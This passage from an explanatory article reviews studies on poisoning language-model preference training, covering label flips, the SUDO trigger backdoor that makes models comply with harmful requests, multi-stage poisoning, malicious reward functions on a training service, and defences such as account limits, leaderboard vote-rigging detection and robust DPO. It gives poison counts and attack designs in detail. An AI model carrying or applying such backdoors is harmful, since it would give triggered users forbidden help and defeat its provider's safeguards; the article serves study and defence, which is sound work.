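*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) examines how few preference labels an attacker needs to reverse. It assumes an attacker who knows the whole dataset and can reverse any label, but cannot add comparisons or change an answer. A single annotator would not normally have this much access.

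They analyse DPO for a simple class of models that describe each answer with a list of numbers, called features. For one comparison, let d be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and let u be the gap r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) from the DPO loss. During training, the comparison pulls the weights by

β σ(−βu) d.

If the attacker reverses the label, it pulls them by

−β σ(βu) d.

Because σ(−βu) and σ(βu) always add up to 1, the reversal changes the pull by exactly −βd, however confident the model already is.

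The attacker needs a set of reversals that cancels the pull of the original data at the point where the attacker wants training to end. If that pull has size G, this takes at least

G / (2β)

reversals. With β at 0.1, for example, a pull of 20 requires at least 100. The formula can show that an attack is too small to work, but not that a larger one will succeed, because the available comparisons may not pull in the right directions. Finding the smallest set that works is also a hard computational problem in general.

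Yang, Xu and Lai tested their search methods on artificial data and on features from a public set of human preferences. Large language models fall outside the simple class of models that the formula covers. Reversing a label still changes the pull in these models, but the amount generally depends on the current weights, so the formula cannot predict how many labels an attack on a commercial assistant would need.

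### A jailbreak made from false labels

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and compares answers but does not write the answers. The attacker writes a harmful request, adds a trigger (the word SUDO in the paper) and marks the more harmful of two answers as the preferred one. The aim is a model that complies with any harmful request containing the trigger.

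This is a feedback attack that creates a jailbreak. Once the company releases the model, anyone who knows the trigger can get an answer to a forbidden request by adding the trigger to it, without skill or repeated attempts. The backdoor is stored in the weights, so it remains until further training removes it.

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack with a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. They added the trigger to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers for those prompts. They then trained reward models on the comparisons and used PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, to train Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights to score well on those reward models.

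Poisoning 212 comparisons (0.5%) cut the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73.3% to 42.5%, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. Corrupting the assistant took about ten times as many poisoned comparisons. The backdoor appeared in both sizes of model at 5%, or about 2,100 comparisons, and became stronger at 10%. When the attacker concentrated on requests about murder, 3% was enough, but the backdoor had little effect on other topics.

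In one published example, a user asks whether to run over somebody blocking the car. With the trigger, both models trained on 10% poisoned data said yes. Without it, they answered only with an ellipsis, which is harmless but might well make a tester wonder why the model had stopped giving proper refusals.

ChatGPT users who see two answers side by side can also write the prompt and choose the better answer, but they would need a working jailbreak to carry out this attack. The annotator sees answers from a model that has not yet learned to refuse, while a deployed model would usually refuse in both answers, leaving no harmful one to prefer.

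Rando and Tramèr thought the 5% they needed might be impractical, but DPO seems to need less. Sanderson and colleagues tried a similar attack on Qwen3 1.7B, using the same Anthropic dataset. With 1.5% of the comparisons poisoned (about 640, if they used the whole dataset), the model complied with 92.8% of harmful requests containing the trigger. They also cite a 2025 study that found DPO easier to poison than PPO.

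### Attackers who write whole comparisons

An attacker with still more access can write the prompt and both answers. Two 2024 studies, Best-of-Venom and PoisonBench, examined poisoned preference data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* adapted PoisonBench's training procedure for the October 2026 test in which DPO was very poor at teaching models to speak negatively about AI.

That attack succeeded only 30% of the time on Pythia and 7% on Qwen, even though both models had learned the poisoned pairs almost perfectly. After training, Pythia gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in 98.7% of those pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%.

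Models trained with DPO can also learn an attack well. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images as well as text. With 5% of the comparisons poisoned, the attack succeeded 86.0% of the time on one task.

| What the attacker controls | Study | Poisoned data | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Chen and colleagues | 1% of prompts | Toxicity score up to twice as high with the trigger |
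| Prompts and corrected code | Sun and colleagues | A small number of samples | Vulnerable code, advertisements, malicious libraries |
| Prompts and labels, PPO | Rando and Tramèr | 5%, about 2,100 comparisons | Backdoor for harmful requests in Llama-2 7B and 13B |
| Prompts and labels, DPO | Sanderson and colleagues | 1.5%, about 640 comparisons | 92.8% success on Qwen3 1.7B |
| Whole comparisons, DPO | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 10% of comparisons | 30% on Pythia-2.8B, 7% on Qwen2.5-7B |
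| Whole comparisons, DPO | *DPOison-VL* | 5% of comparisons | 86.0% on one task with Qwen3-VL-8B |

More access should make a given attack easier, but the table can't show this because the attackers had different goals. It may be easier to teach a model to comply with a harmful request than to give an unprompted opinion about AI, since an untuned model would often comply anyway.

### Is it the count or the share?

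Most earlier studies reported the poisoned share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If they are right, an attack does not become harder as companies collect more data.

Researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger and gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

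Souly and colleagues found the same pattern later in training, when they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the fine-tuning service OpenAI offers its customers.

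Rando and Tramèr had suggested the opposite, that the share of poisoned examples matters more than the number, but their evidence is less convincing. Two passes of PPO with 3% poisoned data produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, although the model saw more poisoned prompts in total (about 2,550 against 2,130). But half of the 2,550 were repeats, and the reward model in the two-pass run had learned from fewer poisoned comparisons.

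A raw count of poisoned examples can be as misleading as a percentage, because repeated examples seem to be less effective than varied ones. In another experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the attacker tried to teach a model to label any text about AI as negative. With 100 varied examples among 10,000, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. With 200 examples made by repeating or paraphrasing about 50 originals, it succeeded less than 8% of the time.

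Theory seems to suggest that the share of poisoned examples matters more than their number. Yang, Xu and Lai cite a result that an attacker who adds comparisons to a dataset must add them in proportion to its size. This need not contradict the experiments, because the number an attacker needs also depends on whether honest users have rated the same thing.

Suppose p hostile users prefer olive oil A to B in answers to the same question, and h honest users prefer B to A. When DPO training starts, every comparison pushes equally hard, so the net push towards A is proportional to p − h. If training continues until the pushes balance, the change Δ in the log-odds of A against B satisfies

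σ(βΔ) = p / (p + h).

Only the hostile share matters here, and 200 hostile ratings lose to 300 honest ones. Now suppose the hostile users add a trigger that no honest user ever types. For that prompt h is zero, and a million honest ratings of other questions provide little direct opposition. What matters then is whether the model has seen enough poisoned examples to learn the trigger. (A real model also applies what it learns from one prompt to others, so the separation is never this clean.)

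For a feedback attacker, the relevant figure is therefore the poisoned share of ratings on the target prompt and similar questions. That share was probably close to 100% for the imaginary animal in the coin-flip experiment.

### Why 250 documents says little about ratings

The pretraining result does not show that 250 hostile ratings could plant a false fact in every model. The clean documents did almost nothing to train the trigger away, whereas a false claim about a familiar subject has to overcome both what the model has already learned and honest ratings. The false claim must also appear when other users ask ordinary questions that contain no trigger string.

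The behaviour was also crude, since a model can learn to produce gibberish without learning anything about the world. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the result applies to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

The attackers also had different access. Souly and colleagues wrote every poisoned document in full, at an average of about 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in all. A user who clicks thumbs up gives one rating of text the model wrote.

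Another difference is that ratings enter near the end of training, so less training follows them before release, which may favour an attacker who submits ratings. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later training on example answers. Other researchers found that backdoors could survive such training in larger models, though they had not planted them during pretraining. The effects of poisoned ratings may still have to survive honest ratings in the next update.

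### Poison in successive stages of training

Sanderson and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker poisons more than one stage of training. They trained a model on example answers, including 4,500 refusals, and then on human preferences. In the first stage, the attacker replaced some refusals with harmful answers and added a trigger to the requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the attack succeed over 90% of the time. Clean preference training with DPO or PPO then reduced this to nearly zero.

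The backdoor seemed to be gone, but it made a later attack easier. The next table shows attack success on Qwen3 1.7B after DPO. The paper gives only percentages, so the counts for the preference stage are estimates that assume the full dataset of 42,500 comparisons.

| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned comparisons | Approximate total | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | None | 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (640) | 640 | 92.8% |
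| 0.5% (about 22) | 1% (425) | 450 | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (210) | 300 | 60.8% |

The attack in the last row probably used fewer poisoned examples than the one above it, so its lower success rate is not surprising. Sanderson and colleagues call it the larger budget (2.5% against 1.5%) because they add the percentages together, but those percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. Their main finding still holds, because the split attack in the third row beat the DPO-only attack with fewer examples.

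PPO was harder to poison. Corrupting up to 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect when the example answers were clean. When the attacker poisoned both the example answers and the comparisons, the attack succeeded on the larger models but failed on Qwen3 1.7B, even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned.

This raises a doubt about Rando and Tramèr's 5% figure. For simplicity, they also included the poisoned data in the earlier stage, when the model trains on example answers, so their attack covered two stages. They say the attack also works when the earlier stage is clean. Sanderson and colleagues' result suggests otherwise, although the two studies used different models and training settings.

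The strong results came from using the same trigger in both stages, although the paper describes these attacks as collaboration between adversaries. When Sanderson and colleagues gave each stage its own trigger, the later trigger dominated after DPO and neither had much effect after PPO. Attackers who don't know of each other are therefore unlikely to help each other much. Ordinary users also have no access to the example answers, unless the company trains on text that users write, such as corrected code.

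### Customers who supply their own reward function

Some companies let customers train a private copy of a model with reinforcement learning. The customer provides the prompts and a reward function (a program that scores the model's answers), and the company's software generates the answers and updates the weights. A malicious customer can choose prompts and ratings, as in a feedback attack, but also supplies all the ratings, so there are no honest ones to counteract them.

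In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) tried this on Tinker, a commercial training service, using a reward function that gave harmful answers high scores. They report that such an attack can cost as little as $20. The table shows another model's ratings of how harmful the answers from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B were on three sets of harmful requests.

| Test | Harmful score before | Harmful score after |
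|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5.34 | 53.00 |
| AdvBench | 0.17 | 67.69 |
| HarmBench | 0.25 | 79.20 |

The average rose from 1.92 before training to 66.63 after. The paper gives the starting average as 0.21 because it leaves out BeaverTails, but the rise is large either way. The trained model also explained how to attack software containers, a subject that Huang, Balashankar and colleagues did not find in the training data.

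The service stores the altered copy for the customer who trained it, and everyone else continues to use the original. For as long as the company keeps the copy available, the attacker has a model that answers harmful requests without a trigger or a jailbreak. The attacker can use it to get help with a crime, but not to change what other people read.

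## How can a provider keep hostile ratings out of training?

A provider can check ratings at several points between a user's rating and the release of a new model, but no single check stops every attack. Researchers have tested few of these checks on language models, so some of the best evidence comes from vote rigging on model leaderboards.

### Why jailbreak filters can miss a feedback attack

A jailbreak filter checks prompts and answers for forbidden content, so it can miss a feedback attack that contains none. In the coin-flip attack, the provider permits both the prompt and the rating, and the harm appears only after training, when somebody else asks about the wag and gets a false answer. An output filter doesn't block that answer because it is false but not forbidden.

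Filters help against an attacker who wants to teach the model forbidden content, because the model must first produce that content in a conversation the filter inspects.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes manipulated feedback as live data poisoning, separate from prompt injection. To detect direct prompt injection, it recommends searching the prompt for signs such as an order to ignore earlier rules or a fake separator between parts of the text. A coin-flip prompt needs neither of these, and a feedback attack is more likely to show up as a pattern across conversations, such as many ratings that favour the same unusual claim.

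### Limits per account

The simplest defence is to count only a few ratings from each account in each update. Suppose an attack needs 250 poisoned ratings and the provider counts at most five per account in each update. The attacker would then need 50 accounts to reach that number in one update, or 50 updates with a single account. At five major updates a year, roughly OpenAI's pace with GPT-4o, 50 updates would take ten years, and the early ratings would have to keep their effect through all the later training.

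Having to open fifty accounts will not stop a determined attacker if each one takes only an email address. But the attacker could need many more accounts if success depends on the share of ratings that are hostile. The table assumes the provider has a million ratings in total.

| What the attack needs | Hostile ratings | Accounts at five ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number, whatever the size of the dataset | 250 | 50 |
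| 1.5% of all ratings | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| 10% of all ratings | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| A majority against 1,000 honest ratings of the same question | 1,001 | 201 |

The two percentages match the poisoned shares in Sanderson and colleagues' DPO backdoor and in the main coin-flip experiment. Neither is known to be the minimum needed to poison a commercial assistant. The last row may be the most realistic for a familiar subject. But if nobody else rates the target question, the attacker may again need only 50 accounts.

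A limit also discards honest feedback. A programmer who rates 60 answers between updates loses 55 of those ratings, and people who use an assistant all day may be among its best judges. Under the share-based rows, losing honest ratings also helps the attacker. If the limit cut the million ratings to 400,000, an attacker who needed a tenth of them would need 8,000 accounts instead of 20,000. The provider could avoid some of this loss by keeping all 60 ratings and giving them the combined weight of five.

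There seems to be no published test of account limits in preference tuning. A company that separates ratings from user IDs, as Anthropic does, would have to apply the limits first.

### Coordinated and scripted ratings

One person who controls fifty accounts may leave traces, such as accounts all created in the same week, ratings all on the same subject, or clicks at suspiciously regular intervals.

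Online shops and other recommender systems have faced fake accounts and ratings for years. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that older detectors are limited because they rely on rules of thumb or labelled examples of fraud. A newer system, LoRec, uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be a fraud and gives suspicious users less weight in training. An honest user who looks suspicious therefore keeps some influence, which deletion would remove.

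Chatbot ratings are harder to group than product reviews. Two fake reviewers who promote the same olive oil rate the same product page, but two hostile chatbot users can ask differently worded questions and approve answers that make the same claim. The provider would have to work out that the claim is the same.

Researchers have also tested defences for model leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A crude attacker votes for a favoured model when it appears, and abstains or declares a tie in every other match. According to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), a site can detect such voters by their repeated identical votes. Attackers who voted in every match were harder to stop, and still moved their model up by more than six places after the researchers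 filtered votes using the usual win rate between each pair of models.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a detector that could identify attackers who voted at random in matches that did not involve their model. Attackers easily avoided it by following the public ranking in those matches. Publishing a slightly altered ranking helped catch people who copied it, but made the ranking less useful to everyone else.

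An attacker who rates a chatbot's answers can look normal without a ranking, by honestly rating answers to unrelated questions. Limiting the number of ratings per account means the attacker needs more accounts to do this. If an account is allowed five ratings and uses three as honest cover, only two are left for the attack, so 250 poisoned ratings take 125 accounts instead of 50.

An attacker who never casts a dishonest vote is harder still to detect. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who knows that a model is unusually good in one language, writes every prompt in that language and votes for the better answer each time. A detector of dishonest votes would find nothing wrong with these votes. Someone promoting an olive oil could do much the same by asking only questions for which that brand really is a good answer. The researchers simulated the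 language attack and two other kinds using more than 100,000 real votes, and added as many as 10,000 votes in the voting and prompting attacks. Each kind could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places.

Scripts often reuse prompts, so a provider could also ignore or down-weight ratings of prompts it has seen before, as *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests for votes. An attacker could evade this by having a language model vary the prompts, and already has a reason to do so, because varied examples tend to poison a model more effectively. Honest users often ask the same popular questions, so ignoring repeats would also discard many of the ratings that might outvote an attack.

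### Prompts that dictate the answer

In the simplest coin-flip prompt, the false sentence appears word for word in both the prompt and the answer. A provider could stop this version by discarding ratings of answers that mostly copy the prompt. Searching for the word "coin" would not be enough, because Hillel and colleagues also asked for a random bit and presented the choice as a game.

A more general check would compare how likely the answer is with and without the instructions around the question. The sentence about the jungle animal has roughly an even chance after the coin-flip prompt and almost none after "What is a wag?", so the instructions must have produced it. But a good summary of a pasted document would also fail this check, because it is very unlikely without the document. Translations, corrected essays and choices between two proposed titles would fail too, and the provider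 would lose honest feedback on all of them.

The attacker can also dictate less of the answer. A prompt for insecure code can let the model write the whole program and specify a choice for only one setting. The program then looks like the model's own work because the model wrote nearly all of it. Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, and there seems to be no published estimate of how many hostile or honest ratings a check on prompts would remove.

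### Checks by annotators and model judges

The provider could pay people to read the rated conversations that remain. At one minute each, a million conversations would take one person about eight years of full-time work, so the provider would probably check only a sample. If reviewers read a random 1%, they would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) of seeing at least one of 250 hostile ratings. But they might well take that rating for an honest mistake, since the conversation would contain no sign of the other 249. Even a veto over bad answers can leave subtler manipulation in place, as the experiment with simulated users showed.

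A provider can have a language model read every conversation and judge the user's ratings, but the model tends to make more mistakes where users' feedback is most valuable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between a corrected answer and an uncorrected one, both written by a smaller model. It chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, and 72.2% when it had needed a user's feedback. A provider that discarded every rating its judge disagreed with would lose some of the corrections that the judge could not have made without users.

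An attacker could exploit the same weakness by choosing claims that the judge cannot check, such as claims about an event from last week. A search engine would help the judge check recent news, unless the attacker had also planted web pages.

The study used a filter to catch complaints that reflect only one user's taste, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of its decisions in a sample of 165. Such a filter would do little to stop a planted fact, because a fact about an animal appears to apply to everyone who asks.

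### DPO when some labels are false

Some hostile ratings will probably get through, so a provider might also change the training method to limit their effect. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a way to do this with DPO. The defence, published in October 2026, builds on their earlier result that, in a simple class of models, reversing a label changes a comparison's pull on the weights by a fixed amount. The provider gives each comparison a score equal to the size of that change,

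s = β ‖d‖,

where ‖d‖ is the length of d, the difference between the two answers' features. Reversing the label changes d to −d but leaves its length the same, so the provider can calculate the score without knowing whether anyone has reversed the label. The provider then removes the K comparisons with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of reversed labels it expects. A softer version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight.

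The method comes with a guarantee, provided that the model belongs to the simple class, the weights stay within a fixed distance of their starting values, and the attacker reverses no more than K labels. Let N be the number of comparisons, S the sum of the K highest scores, and δ the highest score that remains after trimming. The average pull on the weights then differs from that of the full, honest dataset by at most

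(Kδ + S) / N + Kδ / (N − K).

The first term accounts for honest information lost to trimming, and the second for reversed labels that survive it. The limit holds whichever labels the attacker chooses, even if the attacker knows about the defence. With some further conditions on the data and training procedure, it also limits how far the final weights can be from those that honest data would have produced, however long training continues.

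However, the guarantee does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing, and Yang and colleagues say that it does not rank the methods. By the same reasoning, K reversed labels can change the average pull in plain DPO by at most S / N, which is a tighter limit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 10, the other 900 have a score of 1, and K is 100. The limit for plain DPO is 1. With trimming, the reversed labels that survive can contribute only 0.11, but the allowance for lost data adds 1.1, which brings the limit to about 1.2. The real loss may be much smaller than this allowance, so only experiments can show whether trimming helps.

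For their main experiments, they trained on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts and reversed 30% of the labels, a deliberately severe test. They then measured how far each resulting model was from one trained with plain DPO on honest labels, using the KL divergence over 100 candidate answers per prompt, where lower is better. The penalty in the table discourages large changes to the model's starting weights.

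| Training method | Random labels reversed | Highest-scoring labels reversed | Labels chosen to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction designed for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming's excellent result in the middle column comes from a test in which the attacker reversed exactly the labels that trimming removes. In the last column, the attacker chose labels to steer the model towards a particular goal. Trimming removed only 42% of those labels and did slightly worse than plain DPO. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement in that column, and trimming added a little more. The correction for random errors did best against random reversals but far worse than plain DPO against the targeted attack,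 so a provider that mistakes deliberate attacks for random errors could make the damage worse.

The defence can also make the result worse when the attack is small. Yang and colleagues ran targeted attacks on three datasets, using 6,000 comparisons from each. With 5% of the labels reversed, the result of trimming with the penalty was 2 to 2.6 times as far from the honest result as that of plain DPO. With 20% reversed, trimming with the penalty came closer than plain DPO on all three datasets. A provider therefore needs some idea of the attack's size to judge whether the defence is worthwhile.

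None of these experiments trained a full language model. The main ones trained 384 weights on top of a frozen model that turns text into numbers. In a full model the scores would change during training, so the provider could not calculate them in advance.

### Why the coin-flip attack may not fit

The coin-flip attack may fall outside this theory because the attacker chooses the prompts as well as the ratings. The theory assumes an honest dataset in which somebody has reversed some of the labels, and the defence is meant to recover the result of training on the original ones. A coin-flip attacker adds new examples, which have no original labels to recover. The labels may not even be false, because when a user asks for a random choice between two sentences, neither choice is better than the other.

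A provider could decide that raters should always prefer the true sentence and treat any other preference as a reversed label. Trimming might still keep the hostile comparisons, because it removes pairs of answers with very different features, and the attacker can write two sentences that are nearly alike. Each such pair would change the weights only slightly, but hundreds would shift them in much the same direction. The method would also need changes before a provider could use it with KTO, because a single thumbs-up is not a comparison.

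### Tests before release

General benchmarks are a poor way to find one planted claim, as the wag experiment showed. After the false-news attack, Zephyr's score on TinyMMLU rose by about 2%. Even if one question in a 10,000-question exam concerned the planted claim, a wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points.

A targeted test can find much more, but the tester has to know the subject, the false claim, the kind of question that brings it out and any trigger the attack uses. An open question would usually have missed the false claim about the wag, which showed up mainly in two-option tests. The tester also needs the previous model's results for comparison, because Zephyr already chose the false story 34% of the time before the false-news attack.

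The ratings could supply some of this information. A provider could list the claims in approved answers, pick out those the old model would hardly ever make, and ask both the old and new models about them. A claim that became much more common after training would deserve a closer look. This takes many samples, because the provider would have to ask about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a false answer that appears 1% of the time.

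An attacker could hide one important claim among hundreds of harmless novelties. Honest updates would also cause false alarms, for example when the model learns real news. The test discards no feedback by itself, but honest users would lose their improvements if a false alarm led the provider to abandon an update. Hillel and colleagues' measurements show that a before-and-after comparison can reveal an attack when the tester knows which claim to check. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well a provider could find the claim from ratings alone.

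### Rolling back a poisoned model

A provider can restore an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, if a poisoned version reaches the public. That stops the poisoned version from misleading more people, but only after somebody notices the problem. A false claim about an obscure subject might survive several updates, and restoring a clean version would then undo the honest improvements made since. The provider would also have to find and delete the hostile ratings, or the next round of training could teach the model the claim again.

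Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a way to automatically reject poisoned updates when a model learns in repeated rounds. An unusually large change in the weights can suggest poisoning, but it could also come from an honest update that corrects earlier poison. Their method therefore compares two successive updates in a way that cancels out the influence of earlier rounds, and rejects the update if the comparison reveals an anomaly.

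Under the theory's assumptions, the model still approaches the best achievable performance if the attacker poisons only a limited number of rounds. But if the attacker poisons a constant fraction of rounds and shifts the data each time, in some cases no method of the type studied can guarantee this, because the poisoning looks like a genuine change in the data.

Someone who submits hostile ratings before every update would resemble this second attacker, but Hu and Duan analyse attacks that damage a model's overall performance, and their theory does not cover users' ratings. A single planted claim might change the weights so little that comparing updates would miss it, even if the attacker had poisoned only one round.
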